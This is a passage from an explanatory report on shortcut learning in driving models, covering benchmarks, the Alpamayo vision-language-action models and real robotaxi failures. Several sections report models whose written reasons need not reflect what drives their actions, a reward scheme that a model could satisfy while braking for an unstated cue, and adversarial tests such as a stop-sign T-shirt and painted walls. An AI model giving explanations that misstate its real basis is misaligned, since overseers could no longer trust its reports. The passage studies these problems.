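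A test like this can't usefully show whether a model responds to hats. Suppose a model needlessly slows by 1 metre per second behind people wearing hats. Its planned positions are then wrong by 1, 2 and 3 metres after one, two and three seconds, or 2 metres on average. If one frame in a hundred has a person in a hat directly ahead, this adds at most 0.02 metres to the model's overall error, the same as the gap between VAD and Ego-MLP in the table.

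### Harder tests

In response, later benchmarks mostly let the planner drive the car. Bench2Drive, built on CARLA, has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of difficult situation, such as merging or overtaking. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lists many planners' results on it. The blind planner of Zhai and colleagues completed none of the routes successfully. VAD completed 15%, so seeing helped, but VAD still failed on most routes despite its excellent nuScenes score.

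The open-loop format was only part of the problem. On Bench2Drive's own recordings, the blind planner had an open-loop error of 3.64 metres, against 0.91 for VAD. On *DriveE2E* (2025), another closed-loop benchmark, the blind planner had the largest open-loop error of the models tested and also drove worst, with a success rate of 1%. *DriveE2E* argues that open-loop tests keep some value if the recorded driving is varied enough. That seems right for ego status, which stops predicting the car's path well once the car has to do something new. Varied manoeuvres would help less with the hat, because the link between hats and bad driving would remain if all the recordings came from one town.

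### Remedies and the shortcuts they remove

Several teams have since tried to train the shortcut away. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, use a formula from causal inference called backdoor adjustment. To estimate the effect of a cue S on an outcome Y when a third factor Z influences both, it averages over Z as Z occurs in general:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, Z) × P(Z)

In the invented first city, drivers in hats are erratic 5.4% of the time and bareheaded drivers 2.3%, only because old drivers wear more hats. With age as Z, the adjusted figure is 8% × 0.10 + 2% × 0.90 = 2.6% for both groups, so the difference disappears. With a Z unrelated to age, such as the day of the week, the figures stay at 5.4% and 2.3%.

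The formula therefore works only with the right Z. CausalVAD runs an existing planner over the training set and groups the planner's internal descriptions into ten typical contexts for objects, three for parts of the map and six for moving road users. Its network then estimates how much of each new description these contexts predict, and subtracts part of it. This only roughly approximates the formula, and nothing suggests that the six contexts for road users would separate old drivers from young ones.

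AdaptiveAD changes the architecture instead. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that planners like VAD mix ego status into their representation of the scene too early. Their planner has one branch that represents the scene without ego status, another that uses ego status, and a third component that combines the two branches' proposals.

On the standard nuScenes test, CausalVAD cut the average error of a small version of VAD from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and its collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. AdaptiveAD cut the full version's average error from 0.61 to 0.47 metres and its collision rate from 0.28% to 0.12%. These baselines differ from the earlier figures for VAD because each team retrained it. Both teams then repeated the false-speed test.

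| Average error | True speed | Speed set to zero | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small VAD | 0.74 m | 6.94 m | 6.20 m |
| CausalVAD | 0.54 m | 4.80 m | 4.26 m |
| VAD | 0.61 m | 5.54 m | 4.93 m |
| AdaptiveAD | 0.47 m | 4.08 m | 3.61 m |

The remedies reduced the error in metres caused by a false speed by a little under a third. That error was still roughly nine times each planner's normal error in every row. The remedies helped more when the false speed was an absurd 100 metres per second, where the small VAD had an error of 18.31 metres and CausalVAD had 6.01 metres. Both papers describe reliance on ego status as greatly reduced, but "somewhat reduced" would be fairer.

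Results were similar in closed-loop driving. When the speed reading was set to zero, AdaptiveAD's driving score on Bench2Drive, which runs from 0 to 100, fell from 49.47 to 19.91, and VAD's fell from 44.35 to 14.63. AdaptiveAD scored higher in both conditions, but the wrong speed reading still cut its score by 60%.

Huang and colleagues instead blame the human paths used for training. They argue that these paths contain quirks of style and small errors, and that a model that copies these will associate them with things that didn't cause them. Their method, perception-guided self-supervision, replaces much of the human path as a training target. The planner learns to pick a lane and follow its centre, which it locates with its own perception, and is penalised for any path that would overlap the predicted position of another road user.

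The driving score on Bench2Drive was 78.08, compared with 42.35 for VAD, and successful routes rose from 15% to 48.64%. The team measured success in merging and overtaking to see which part mattered. The imitation-only version succeeded 14.89% of the time. Following the lane centre raised this to 25.35%, choosing among lanes to 34.10%, and avoiding other road users to 54.17%. A version with no imitation score still succeeded 33.40% of the time, even though its paths were on average 2.89 metres from the recorded ones, so how closely a model copies the demonstrator is evidently not a measure of how well it drives.

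This method might stop a model from swerving sideways for hat-wearers, because the target is now the middle of the lane. It probably wouldn't stop the model from slowing down for them, because the target at each moment is the point on the lane centre nearest to where the human driver was. If the human fell back behind a hat-wearer, the target falls back too.

Nobody has shown that any of the three methods removes a shortcut its designers hadn't thought of. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, a paper on robots, that each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, and that none of these fixes has been shown to work on another form. They study a small network that learns from a human's interventions to correct a robot's planned action. They prove that if the network receives the planned action as an input, learning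 the correction is the same problem as learning the human's whole action from scratch. Their fix is to withhold that input, and with two hours of human data the robot's success rate at plugging in a connector rose from 10% to 53.3%.

Withholding an input, like covering the dashboard, works when engineers know which input is causing the problem and can do without it. They cannot withhold the hat, because it appears in the same image as the brake lights. The only general remedy that Guo, Dong and colleagues recognise is to have an expert correct the model in the situations its own driving leads to, which is expensive. This would probably work for the hat once someone had taken the model to the sunny city, where a supervisor would keep overruling its needless braking behind careful drivers in hats.

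### Unfamiliar objects and a painted wall

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests whether planners can handle things they were not trained on. Earlier CARLA benchmarks largely reused situations from the models' training, so a model could pass by memorising them. Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, an altered stop sign or an unfamiliar kind of obstacle. The table gives the share of routes that each planner completed successfully.

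| Planner | Familiar version | Altered version | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Hand-written program | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

On the altered routes, the seven learned planners succeeded 22.8% less often on average. The researchers had extended the hand-written program, which reads the simulator's internal state, to handle the new situations. Its success rate barely fell, so the routes were possible to drive. SimLingo had the largest drop of any camera-based planner, although it is built on a pretrained vision-language model whose training data must have included many animals and obstacles.

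PlanT 2.0 has no camera and receives the true position and size of every object from the simulator, so no pattern of pixels can mislead it. It still had the largest drop in the table. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, its combined score fell by 69.5%, and Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that it had fitted itself to the exact sizes and positions of the obstacles in its training data. Because a planner can be given perfect object categories and still learn a brittle rule about them, a failure in new conditions does not by itself show that it lacks those categories.

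TransFuser++ failed differently. In one blocked-road scene, it correctly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to drive on at full speed, and the car crashed. A probe for vehicles would have succeeded on that scene.

In another set of scenes, a wall blocked the road, and four out of five walls carried a life-size picture of a road. The four best planners went from nearly perfect scores to zero. SimLingo steered along the painted road and reported a vehicle that was part of the picture. The picture might briefly fool a person too, but TransFuser++ drove into the wall despite also having a laser scanner, which measures distance regardless of what is painted on a surface.

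These planners were trained in a simulator with a small set of objects, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the figures carry over to real roads. A model trained on millions of miles of real video has been exposed to far more kinds of obstacle. The method does carry over, because the two routes in a pair differ in only one thing, so the drop in performance can be attributed to that difference. The same design would work for testing the effect of a hat.

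### Which cues might travel

A model in an unfamiliar situation may imitate the most similar example from its training. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simple simulated scenes of moving and colliding shapes. The generators did almost perfectly on scenes like those in training. On scenes outside that range, they imitated the nearest training example instead of applying a physical rule. Colour mattered most in determining which example was nearest, followed by size, speed and then shape. A driving model that weighted these features in the same order would treat a black hat as more similar to a black headrest than to a straw hat. But the simulated scenes were simple and the networks did not drive, so the result is only a reason to test driving models for this problem.

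In 2024, Lan Feng and colleagues brought several datasets and several models that predict the movements of other road users into one framework, UniTraj. They found that accuracy fell significantly when they tested a model on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. Larger and more varied training data helped. Some of the loss may come from differences in how the datasets were recorded rather than in how people drive in each place. These models work from maps and tracked positions, so they cannot use visual details such as a hat.

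Visible cues about people can improve prediction. In 2014 Julian Kooij and colleagues predicted whether a pedestrian walking towards the road would stop at the kerb. Their model used the pedestrian's head direction, as a sign of whether they had seen the car, along with their distance to the kerb and how close they and the car would come to each other. Its predictions one second ahead were more accurate than those of a model that used only the pedestrian's motion.

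Head direction is more likely than a hat to be a useful cue in another city, because people who have seen a car coming tend to stop for it almost anywhere. Age falls between the two. The hat in the invented example has no comparable reason to be linked to behaviour. No experiment described here changed what another driver was wearing, so this report has no measurement to check that argument against.

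The experiment would be fairly easy in a simulator, where the engineer decides who wears hats. She could train one copy of a model in a town where mostly old people wear them, and another in a town where hats are equally common at every age. If only the first copy slows for hats, it learned to do so from the association between hats and age in its training data. If both slow, there is another cause, perhaps that a brim hides the driver's face.

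She could then retrain the first copy to find out what it had learned. Suppose it slows behind drivers in dark felt hats and drivers in pale straw ones. She retrains it briefly on footage of careful drivers in felt hats only, then tests it on straw hats. If it stops slowing for straw hats too, it was probably using one internal grouping for both. If it still slows for them, it more likely had a separate pattern for each. She would also have to check that it still brakes for red lights and for drivers who are weaving, because a model that had become less cautious in general would also stop slowing for straw hats.

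## Driving models that explain themselves in words

Some driving models can explain their decisions in words. A model that hangs back from the car ahead might write "keep extra distance because the driver ahead may be elderly". Such an explanation names a category explicitly, whereas probes and edited images give only indirect evidence of one. However, a model could write a true sentence about a driver's age without using age to plan the path, or use age without mentioning it. CW-Net's planner had to use the concepts on its display, but most of the models described here can plan without relying on the explanations they write.

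### How Alpamayo-R1 produces a reason and a path

Engineers call these systems vision-language-action models. They build them by training a vision-language model to drive. A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's version, an earlier relative of Alpamayo 2 Super. The model converts camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens, then writes a short reason for its driving decision. A second network, the action expert, generates 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second.

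The action expert can access the language model's stored activity for the images, the motion and the reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that it has this access at every layer. Information about a hat could therefore pass from the image tokens to the planned path even when the reason mentions only a traffic light.

The camera limits the information available to either route. At the image size that *Alpamayo-R1* gives as an example, even the model's telephoto camera would show a brim in a door mirror about as poorly as the one-camera planner's images did, so anything the model wrote about the brim would be close to a guess.

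### Where the reasons come from

NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 video segments with written reasons for the driver's actions. People checked roughly a tenth of the data, and large models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. The labeller looks for causes only in the two seconds before the driver acted, then uses the next six seconds to see what the driver did. This prevents a common mistake in older datasets, which could explain braking by something that had not happened yet. The labeller picks the decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or following the car ahead, but can name any visible cause. Under the instructions, the labeller gives priority to the immediate cause, such as a stopped car ahead rather than the red light beyond it.

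A person or a program infers these reasons from the recorded driving, without asking the driver. In the invented town, a recorded driver falls back behind a man in a brimmed hat. A labeller would probably write "keep distance to the lead vehicle", which is true but leaves out the hat. Training on that example teaches the model to fall back when it detects the brim and to give the distance as its reason.

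### Training the reason and the path to agree

The model first learns to imitate the labelled reasons and recorded paths, then goes through reinforcement learning. It produces several pairs of reasons and paths for each scene and is rewarded for the better ones. Another language model grades each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. A simple program compares the manoeuvre described in the reason with the one in the path, and gives 1 if they match in both speed and steering and 0 otherwise. Further terms reward paths that are smooth, safe and close to the human driver's.

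NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version with half a billion parameters.

| Training | Grade for the reason | Agreement with the path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reward for good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| The same, with a safety reward | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

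Rewarding only good reasons improved the sentences but made them match the driving less well. Adding the agreement reward fixed this, and *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar rule-based reward in another driving model. However, the program checks only the manoeuvre, so "slow down because the driver may be elderly" and "slow down for the speed bump" both score 1 if the car slows. The grade for the reason compares the stated cause with the label, not with whatever produced the path, so a model could earn full marks from both while braking because of the hat.

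### What the model knew before it drove

According to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the released Alpamayo-R1 is based on Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. Like the pretrained vision networks in other planners, Qwen3-VL-8B may well have learned to recognise hats as a category before being trained on any driving footage. Because it was also trained on text, it might have learned common claims about how elderly people drive. The link between hats and erratic driving could then come partly from text, and footage from a sunny city might not remove it.

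Social categories can affect a general-purpose model's driving decisions. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* reports that every model tested stopped more often for some groups of pedestrians than for others, in patterns that differed between models. Qwen-2.5-VL, for example, yielded more to people with lighter skin. These were general-purpose models choosing whether to stop, so the result does not show that the same categories reach a separate action expert.

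Training a language model to drive may also weaken abilities it already had. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affect the car and which are merely visible. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from NVIDIA, answered 70.6% correctly. Alpamayo-1.5, which the paper pairs with it as a driving model with the same language backbone, scored 36.9%, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. The test counted unreadable answers as wrong, so a score that far below chance probably reflects the form of the answers as well as their content. Another driving model scored only 2.3 points below its general counterpart.

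### Good answers to black pictures

If a model says that the driver ahead looks elderly, one can check whether it relied on the image by removing the image and asking again. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 questions about driving scenes. They tested 12 models under 17 conditions: normal images, images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog or a broken camera, and completely black images.

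On multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with the images and 59.5% without them. People scored 93.3% with the images. Other models depended on the images, and the largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without them. On open-ended questions about what would happen next and what the car should do, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score with black images. Another language model graded those answers and evidently gave high marks to sensible general advice about driving.

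The questions often named the camera and the object's position in the image, which helped the models answer. A model can guess that something in the middle of the front view is going straight ahead. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the image damage in the question, many models did worse, and some replied that they could not tell from such an image. The models had some ability to detect the damage but rarely mentioned it unprompted.

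These models are now old. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen and Mammen, 2026) tested five newer ones, including Alpamayo-1.5, on damaged images and found that the effects varied with the model, the dataset and the number of images supplied. An engineer would therefore have to run the black-image test on her own model. If the model still described the driver as elderly from a black image, its description would not be evidence about the hat.

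### Reasoning that mostly adds caution

In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) tested whether models perform better when they have to reason about causes before acting. They trained five small vision-language models on accident videos. One version of each model described the scene and then chose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. The other first wrote a counterfactual, a statement of what would have prevented the accident.

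The counterfactual step made the models more cautious. On ordinary videos with no accident, one version of Qwen2.5-VL chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time with the step, compared with 25% without it. Further training by reinforcement learning did not remove the difference.

Oh and Lee then hid parts of the pre-collision video. People mostly changed their decision only when the object that caused the accident was hidden. The models were not selective. With the counterfactual step, the same Qwen model changed 52.4% of its decisions when the cause was hidden, 54.6% when an irrelevant object was hidden and 51.9% when a random patch of background was hidden. Rates this high suggest that many of its decisions were unstable, and a repeat run with nothing hidden would show how many changed by chance. The counterfactual step also did not clearly change which parts of the image the model's words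 depended on.

Oh and Lee call this a linguistic shortcut, in which the words shift the choice of action without improving the model's grasp of causes. On a separate set of ordinary recordings, where the human driver had moved at least half a metre sideways, models trained without counterfactuals planned such a move 18.9% of the time and models trained with them 5.6%. This can look like progress because a model that rarely moves sideways can still have a low average error, as the rule of driving straight on did on nuScenes. Similarly, a model trained to write about risky drivers might slow down behind everyone. Its braking would then fit its sentence about anyone, including the man in the hat. The tested models had at most seven billion parameters and were not specialised driving systems, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to Alpamayo.

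### Replacing the reason

A more direct test is to keep the images the same, replace the model's sentence, and see whether the planned path changes. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) did this in *VLADriveBench* with models driving in the CARLA simulator. As a control, they put each model's own text back in, which left the path exactly the same.

When Alpamayo-1.5 was given a written reason to brake for a nonexistent car on an empty road, it travelled 20.1 metres less than usual over 5.9 seconds. A reason that mentioned a nonexistent pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 metres. A reason to accelerate lengthened the planned path slightly, so the effect depended on what the words meant and not only on the text having been changed.

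ORION, another driving model, reacted very differently. Inserting a sentence it had produced while braking at other moments shortened its planned path by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened the path by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.846 metres. Yet ORION's stated intentions matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did. Its words and path could agree because both depended on the same images, even if the meaning of the words had little effect on the path.

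Manalu and colleagues found a similar split on real recordings. They deleted the reason or rewrote its decision, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", then subtracted the change in the path caused by a harmless paraphrase. The first two columns below give the remaining change as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras. The last column shows how often an unedited statement about going left or right matched the side where the path ended.

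| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Stated side matched the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19.0% | 8.3% | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | 7.4% | −0.7% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 6.8% | 14.9% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19.5% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text described its direction well, but removing the text mattered more than reversing its meaning. For the Alpamayo models the content mattered more, although their statements about direction were no more accurate than chance. That result may understate their accuracy, because many of the statements concern a nudge around an obstacle, which NVIDIA defines as a temporary move after which the car returns to its lane. A path that goes left and comes back could end on either side. The figure for Alpamayo-R1 doesn't contradict the agreement of 0.85 in NVIDIA's table, because Manalu and colleagues say that the released version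 had no reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning may explain why the words have more influence in Alpamayo-1.5 than in R1, where Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker. They attribute the difference to this training, but note that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data.

Other results suggest a weaker connection between what a model says and how it drives. When Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with texts that called for contradictory manoeuvres, its path did not change, though they tried this on only one scene. Across 13 models, they also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between how well a model answered questions about causes and how well it predicted paths. With so few models, a correlation would need to be about 0.55 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025),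 GPT-4o correctly described a car's situation but then planned a path based on false information in its prompt.

These findings are compatible if the sentence has the most influence when the images are unclear. Nguyen and colleagues treat their measured effects as upper limits because CARLA's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo. They also found that clear camera evidence limited the text's influence. A faint brim in a mirror is weak evidence, so a sentence about the driver could matter more than a sentence about a lorry in plain view.

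### Using reasons to catch mistakes

Engineers can benefit from stated reasons even if the reasons don't produce the path. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of NVIDIA gave Alpamayo-R1 noisy, foggy, dark or overexposed images of 1,996 scenes. When the degraded images changed the written reason, the path moved 5.3 times as far as when the reason stayed the same. Their distance combines all 64 points on the path, which works out at about 2.7 metres per point when the reason changed and 0.5 when it didn't. They propose monitoring the reasons while the car drives and treating a change as a warning.

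A warning of this kind needs only a correlation between changes in the stated reason and errors in the path, so it would still work if noise disturbed the two separately. It would give some false alarms, since darkness changed 39% of the reasons but added only 0.05 metres to the average error. It would also miss the hat, because the model would write the same reason, "keep distance to the lead vehicle", every time.

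Some evidence suggests that writing reasons also improves the driving. Training with reasons reduced Alpamayo-R1's path error on difficult scenes by 12% compared with training on paths alone. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found 11.8% lower error when the model wrote its full reason than when they cut the reason off after one token. They acknowledge that this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning, because it also changes how much text the model produces. A model trained to plan after a full sentence may simply do worse without one.

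The best evidence that editing a model's stated reasons can correct its driving comes from a quiet suburban route in Nguyen and colleagues' simulator. Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck there in all four trials, and its text exposed an error by mentioning speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers replaced the text with a reason to accelerate, the model finished the route every time, although the same edit would be dangerous if the animal were real. In Manalu and colleagues' tests with erased objects, however, the path did not always follow the revised reason.

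### Checking "the driver ahead may be elderly"

To test the effect of the hat, the engineer could change the images and the sentence separately. She would take a clip of the elderly man in his hat and an edited copy showing a young driver without a hat, then run the model on each clip twice, once with the sentence "the driver ahead may be elderly" and once with "the driver ahead looks young". The table gives invented figures for how much the car slows in each case.

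| | "May be elderly" | "Looks young" |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly man in a hat | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| Bareheaded young driver | 0.2 m/s | 0 m/s |

Changing the sentence makes a difference of 0.2 metres per second in both rows, while changing the driver makes a difference of 0.8 in both columns. The sentence has some influence here, but most of the slowing comes from the images without passing through the sentence. A paraphrase such as "the driver ahead may be an older person" should give the same result as the original sentence. If it doesn't, the model is reacting to the wording, as ORION did.

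Even if the sentence had no effect, the model might still use a category of elderly drivers without relying on the words, because the action expert can draw directly on the activity for the images. A large effect would show that the phrase "may be elderly" can make the car slow down, but not that the model applies the phrase to elderly people. To test that, she would have to let the model write its own sentences for the edited clips and see whether it calls the young driver elderly when he wears the hat.

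## What cars on the road have shown

Cars on public roads meet situations that nobody thought to test, and after some of the resulting failures, investigators and companies have published what the software recorded. Most of these cars ran systems that label objects and predict their movements in separate steps, so the records can show whether the software mislabelled an object or wrongly predicted what it would do. For the same reason, these cases are poor evidence of how often end-to-end models fail. Failures of end-to-end models are also harder to diagnose, because such a model need not produce a label or a prediction.

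### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her and the path it had predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
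| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

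The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a goal that depended on its class. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was walking across the road.

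The car had time to stop. It was travelling at 20 metres per second and was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², building up by at most 5 m/s² each second, and within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It still had about 48 metres when the software first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle. By the time the software predicted that she would be in the car's path, the car could no longer stop before reaching her. The software then delayed braking for another second, which Uber had programmed it to do because it was worried about false alarms. The safety operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show.

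The software put the same woman in three different categories in under five seconds. But the changing labels did so much damage only because the software discarded her earlier positions after each change. "Bicycle" was partly right, and software that kept those positions could have detected her movement across the road under any label. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified her and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. The company had made many changes by then, so this does not show which one mattered most.

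Uber's engineers designed the braking delay, the rule that discarded the history and, apparently, the goals. The classifier combined cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. By 2018 developers usually trained such classifiers on labelled examples, but it is unclear from the NTSB's description how much of this one was learned.

### Right object, wrong motion

Software can also classify an object correctly but wrongly predict what it will do next. In March 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. The bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car had detected both sections and recognised that the bus could bend. As the bus pulled out, its rear section hid the front one. The software predicted that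 the front would keep moving and the rear would follow, so it braked too late when the rear slowed.

A cruder system that treated the rear section as a separate obstacle might have avoided this collision, because it would have had no hidden front section to account for. The software's more accurate category supported a prediction that was usually right, but the software gave that prediction too much weight relative to its sensor measurements.

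Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes the crash to a nearly opposite mistake in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She writes that the model estimated the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected lidar data that showed it correctly. On her account, the category was wrong. Cruise's recall filing, which the company wrote and NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), supports the first account in more detail, and Cruise had the car's records.

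Waymo had a similar failure in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. The direction a vehicle faces normally predicts its motion very well, but not when it is being towed backwards. The second collision shows that the error was systematic, but it adds little evidence about how common the error was, because both cars hit the same pickup.

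An earlier Cruise collision, in 2022, is even closer to the hat example. Cruise reported to NHTSA that its car was turning left across traffic as another car approached in a right-turn lane at about 40 mph, 15 mph over the limit. The software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right into the Cruise car's path, and braked. The other car went straight on and hit it. Being in a turning lane is a good cue that a car will turn, as a hat is for erratic driving in the first city. But this car's speed was evidence against a turn, and Cummings says it made one physically impossible. Cruise counted one such collision in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind.

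The companies blame prediction in all three cases, but in these accounts they don't distinguish the parts they trained from the parts they wrote by hand. A network could have learned that vehicles go where they point, or an engineer could have programmed the two halves of a bus to move together, and someone watching from the street couldn't tell which had caused the failure.

### A stop sign on a T-shirt

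In 2024 Jason Carr, who makes videos in Arizona, stood near passing Waymo cars in a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it. Several of the cars stopped in his videos, according to CarScoops. Carr had first stepped out from behind parked cars, and some viewers objected that the software might only have been reacting to a pedestrian. So he tried again from the pavement, and the car still stopped. According to CarExpert, it drove on when he hid the shirt or walked away.

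Hiding the shirt is like editing the sign out of an image while leaving the man in, and the result suggests that the sign caused the cars to stop. The test was informal, though, and the evidence comes from Carr's own videos and press accounts of them. The cars stopped less consistently at night, perhaps because the shirt reflected less light than a real sign.

The software had evidently detected the stop sign on Carr's shirt, where it didn't apply, but stopping may still have been sensible. Carr suggested that it had mistaken him for a road worker holding a stop sign, which drivers are supposed to obey. To distinguish these cases, a system has to represent who has the sign and whether they are holding it or wearing it. Carr could have tested whether the software did this by comparing its response to the shirt with its response to a hand-held sign. He could also have tried a plain red octagon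 to see whether the lettering mattered.

Waymo did not respond to CarScoops' request for comment. The sign detector was probably learned, but a rule to stop for handheld signs could be learned or designed.

### Fixes that did not carry over

Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 shows how a change to one part of a system can cause a failure in another. Its cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drive on before the lights had gone off. In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it had designed the cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no such trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and should move.

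The cars had therefore recognised the bus and begun to respond correctly. Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took precedence, and every affected car had the update by 17 November 2025. The company designed this priority rule, but it does not specify whether the new prediction method was designed or learned.

The incidents continued. The NTSB is investigating several in Austin, including two in January 2026. NHTSA opened a review of the fix in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the regulator as finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. The fix could still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the review opened about 50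 weeks after that. If there had been one incident a week before the update and the rate then fell by 80%, there would have been nine incidents before it and ten after. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The later incidents might also have a different cause, which NHTSA is investigating as part of its review.

Freeway construction zones give clearer evidence of a fix that failed in similar situations. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo updated the software again and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers,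 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a state spokesman said the latest incidents came after corrective measures for those in May. He also cited a car that had apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic. Waymo has since taken all 4,488 of its cars off freeways. A second recall, described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), concerns how the cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. Rivers reports that cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

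A person understands that a ramp sign, a row of cones and a line of patrol cars can all mean that the road ahead is closed. If the software had one category for closed roads and responded to it properly, improving its response to one of these should have helped with the others. The repeated failures are some evidence that it relied on separate cues. But Waymo says that in the May incidents the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both. If only the second happened, the software could still have had a good category for closed roads.

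In its May 2026 flood recall filing, Waymo reports that on faster roads a car might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping (NHTSA, 2026). Here the software detected the hazard but responded too weakly, so better recognition of floods would not have been enough.

### What a good safety record can show

Set against these failures, Waymo's overall record is very good. Rivers cites the company's latest figure, from September 2026, of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Such a comparison divides the fleet's crash rate by a human one:

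reduction = 1 − (fleet crashes / fleet miles) / (human crashes / human miles)

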